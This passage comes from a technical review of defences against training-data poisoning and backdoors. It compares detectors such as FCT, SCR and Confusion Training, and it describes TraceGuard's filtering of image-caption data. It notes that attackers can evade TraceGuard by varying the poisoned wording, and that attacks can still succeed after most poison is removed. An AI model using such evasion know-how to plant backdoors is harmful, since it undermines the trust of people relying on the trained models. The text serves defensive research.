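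They compare SCR with eight other detectors, but not with FCT, SPC or MSPC. Combining their numbers with Zhu and colleagues' to guess how FCT would compare would be risky, because the attacks, poisoning rates and supply of clean images all differ. *RPP* (2026) tested SPC, but mainly on classes of unequal size.

### What each method needs

SCR's results depend on clean images that a defender may not have. At 30 images per class, it needs 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table compares the requirements of the main methods.

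| Method | Images known to be clean | What the defender has to set | Training on the suspect data | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCT | None | Shares to sort as clean and as poisoned | 2 epochs and a short fine-tuning | None |
| MSPC | None | Nothing that depends on the poisoning rate | Full run, then learning a mask | None |
| ABL | None | Share to flag | Early epochs with a modified loss | None |
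| AGPD | At least 1 per class | Thresholds for classes and samples | Full run | None |
| Confusion Training | About 250–2,000 for CIFAR-10 | Weight of the random labels, number of rounds | Several special runs | None |
| VDC | None | Share of answers that must fit the label | None | ChatGPT and InstructBLIP |
| CLIP-guided defence | None | Two percentile cut-offs | Full run | CLIP |
| SCR | 30 per class | Thresholds for classes and samples | Full run | None |

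FCT's main advantage is that it needs only a short training run and no clean images or outside model. Its cut-offs are harder to set than SCR's thresholds, which are based partly on the scores of clean images.

A defender could also combine methods. Qi and colleagues suggest using Meta-Sift to pick the clean images that Confusion Training needs. Xu and colleagues used their CLIP-guided split to supply clean images to older defences, and report that this could work better than using a genuinely clean 5% of the training set. Images from the low end of an FCT ranking might similarly serve as SCR's clean references. One risk is that a poisoned bird among the references could help reconstruct other poisoned birds and shrink their residuals.

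### Beyond image classification

Nearly all these results concern small image classifiers. Qi and colleagues also tested Confusion Training on Ember, a dataset for recognising malware. Confusion Training relies on random labels, which don't require the data to be images. Transformation-based detection is harder to apply to malware because a file has no obvious equivalent of a rotation.

Image-text data is a harder case because it may have no fixed list of classes. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) filter collections of images paired with captions, instructions or answers. They argue that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples reinforce one another, and that this should leave patterns across the collection. TraceGuard looks for these patterns with a fixed, publicly available CLIP model, so the defender doesn't have to train on the suspect data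 first.

One of TraceGuard's six measures is similar to FCT. For each image, TraceGuard finds the ten most similar images and computes how well the original caption matches their captions. It then deletes short pieces of the caption in turn and records the largest improvement in the match. If an attacker has added a target phrase to the caption of a dog picture, deleting the phrase should make the caption more like those of other dog pictures. Both methods alter a sample and measure a model's response, but TraceGuard uses a model that was not trained on the poisoned data.

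The other measures include how often a phrase recurs and whether images and captions have the same neighbours. TraceGuard ranks every example in several ways and looks for examples near the top of more than one ranking. It decides how much to remove based on how clearly those examples stand out.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the best of the other filters, removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. Many of these attacks use captions that plausibly describe their images, so a check for mismatches between image and caption misses them.

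High detection rates didn't always stop the attack. Li and colleagues removed 91% of the poisoned samples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack success rate afterwards was 94%. In a separate control, removing all the poisoned samples lowered it to 1.6%.

TraceGuard also has trouble when there is little or no poison. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, it missed the poison at all four rates tested between 0% and 5%. On single-source collections with no poison, it still removed 5–10% of the examples, and it removed 20% of a mixed collection. An attacker who knew the method could get past it by varying the wording. For one text-based attack, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poison found to 13%, although the ASR after filtering was only 16%.
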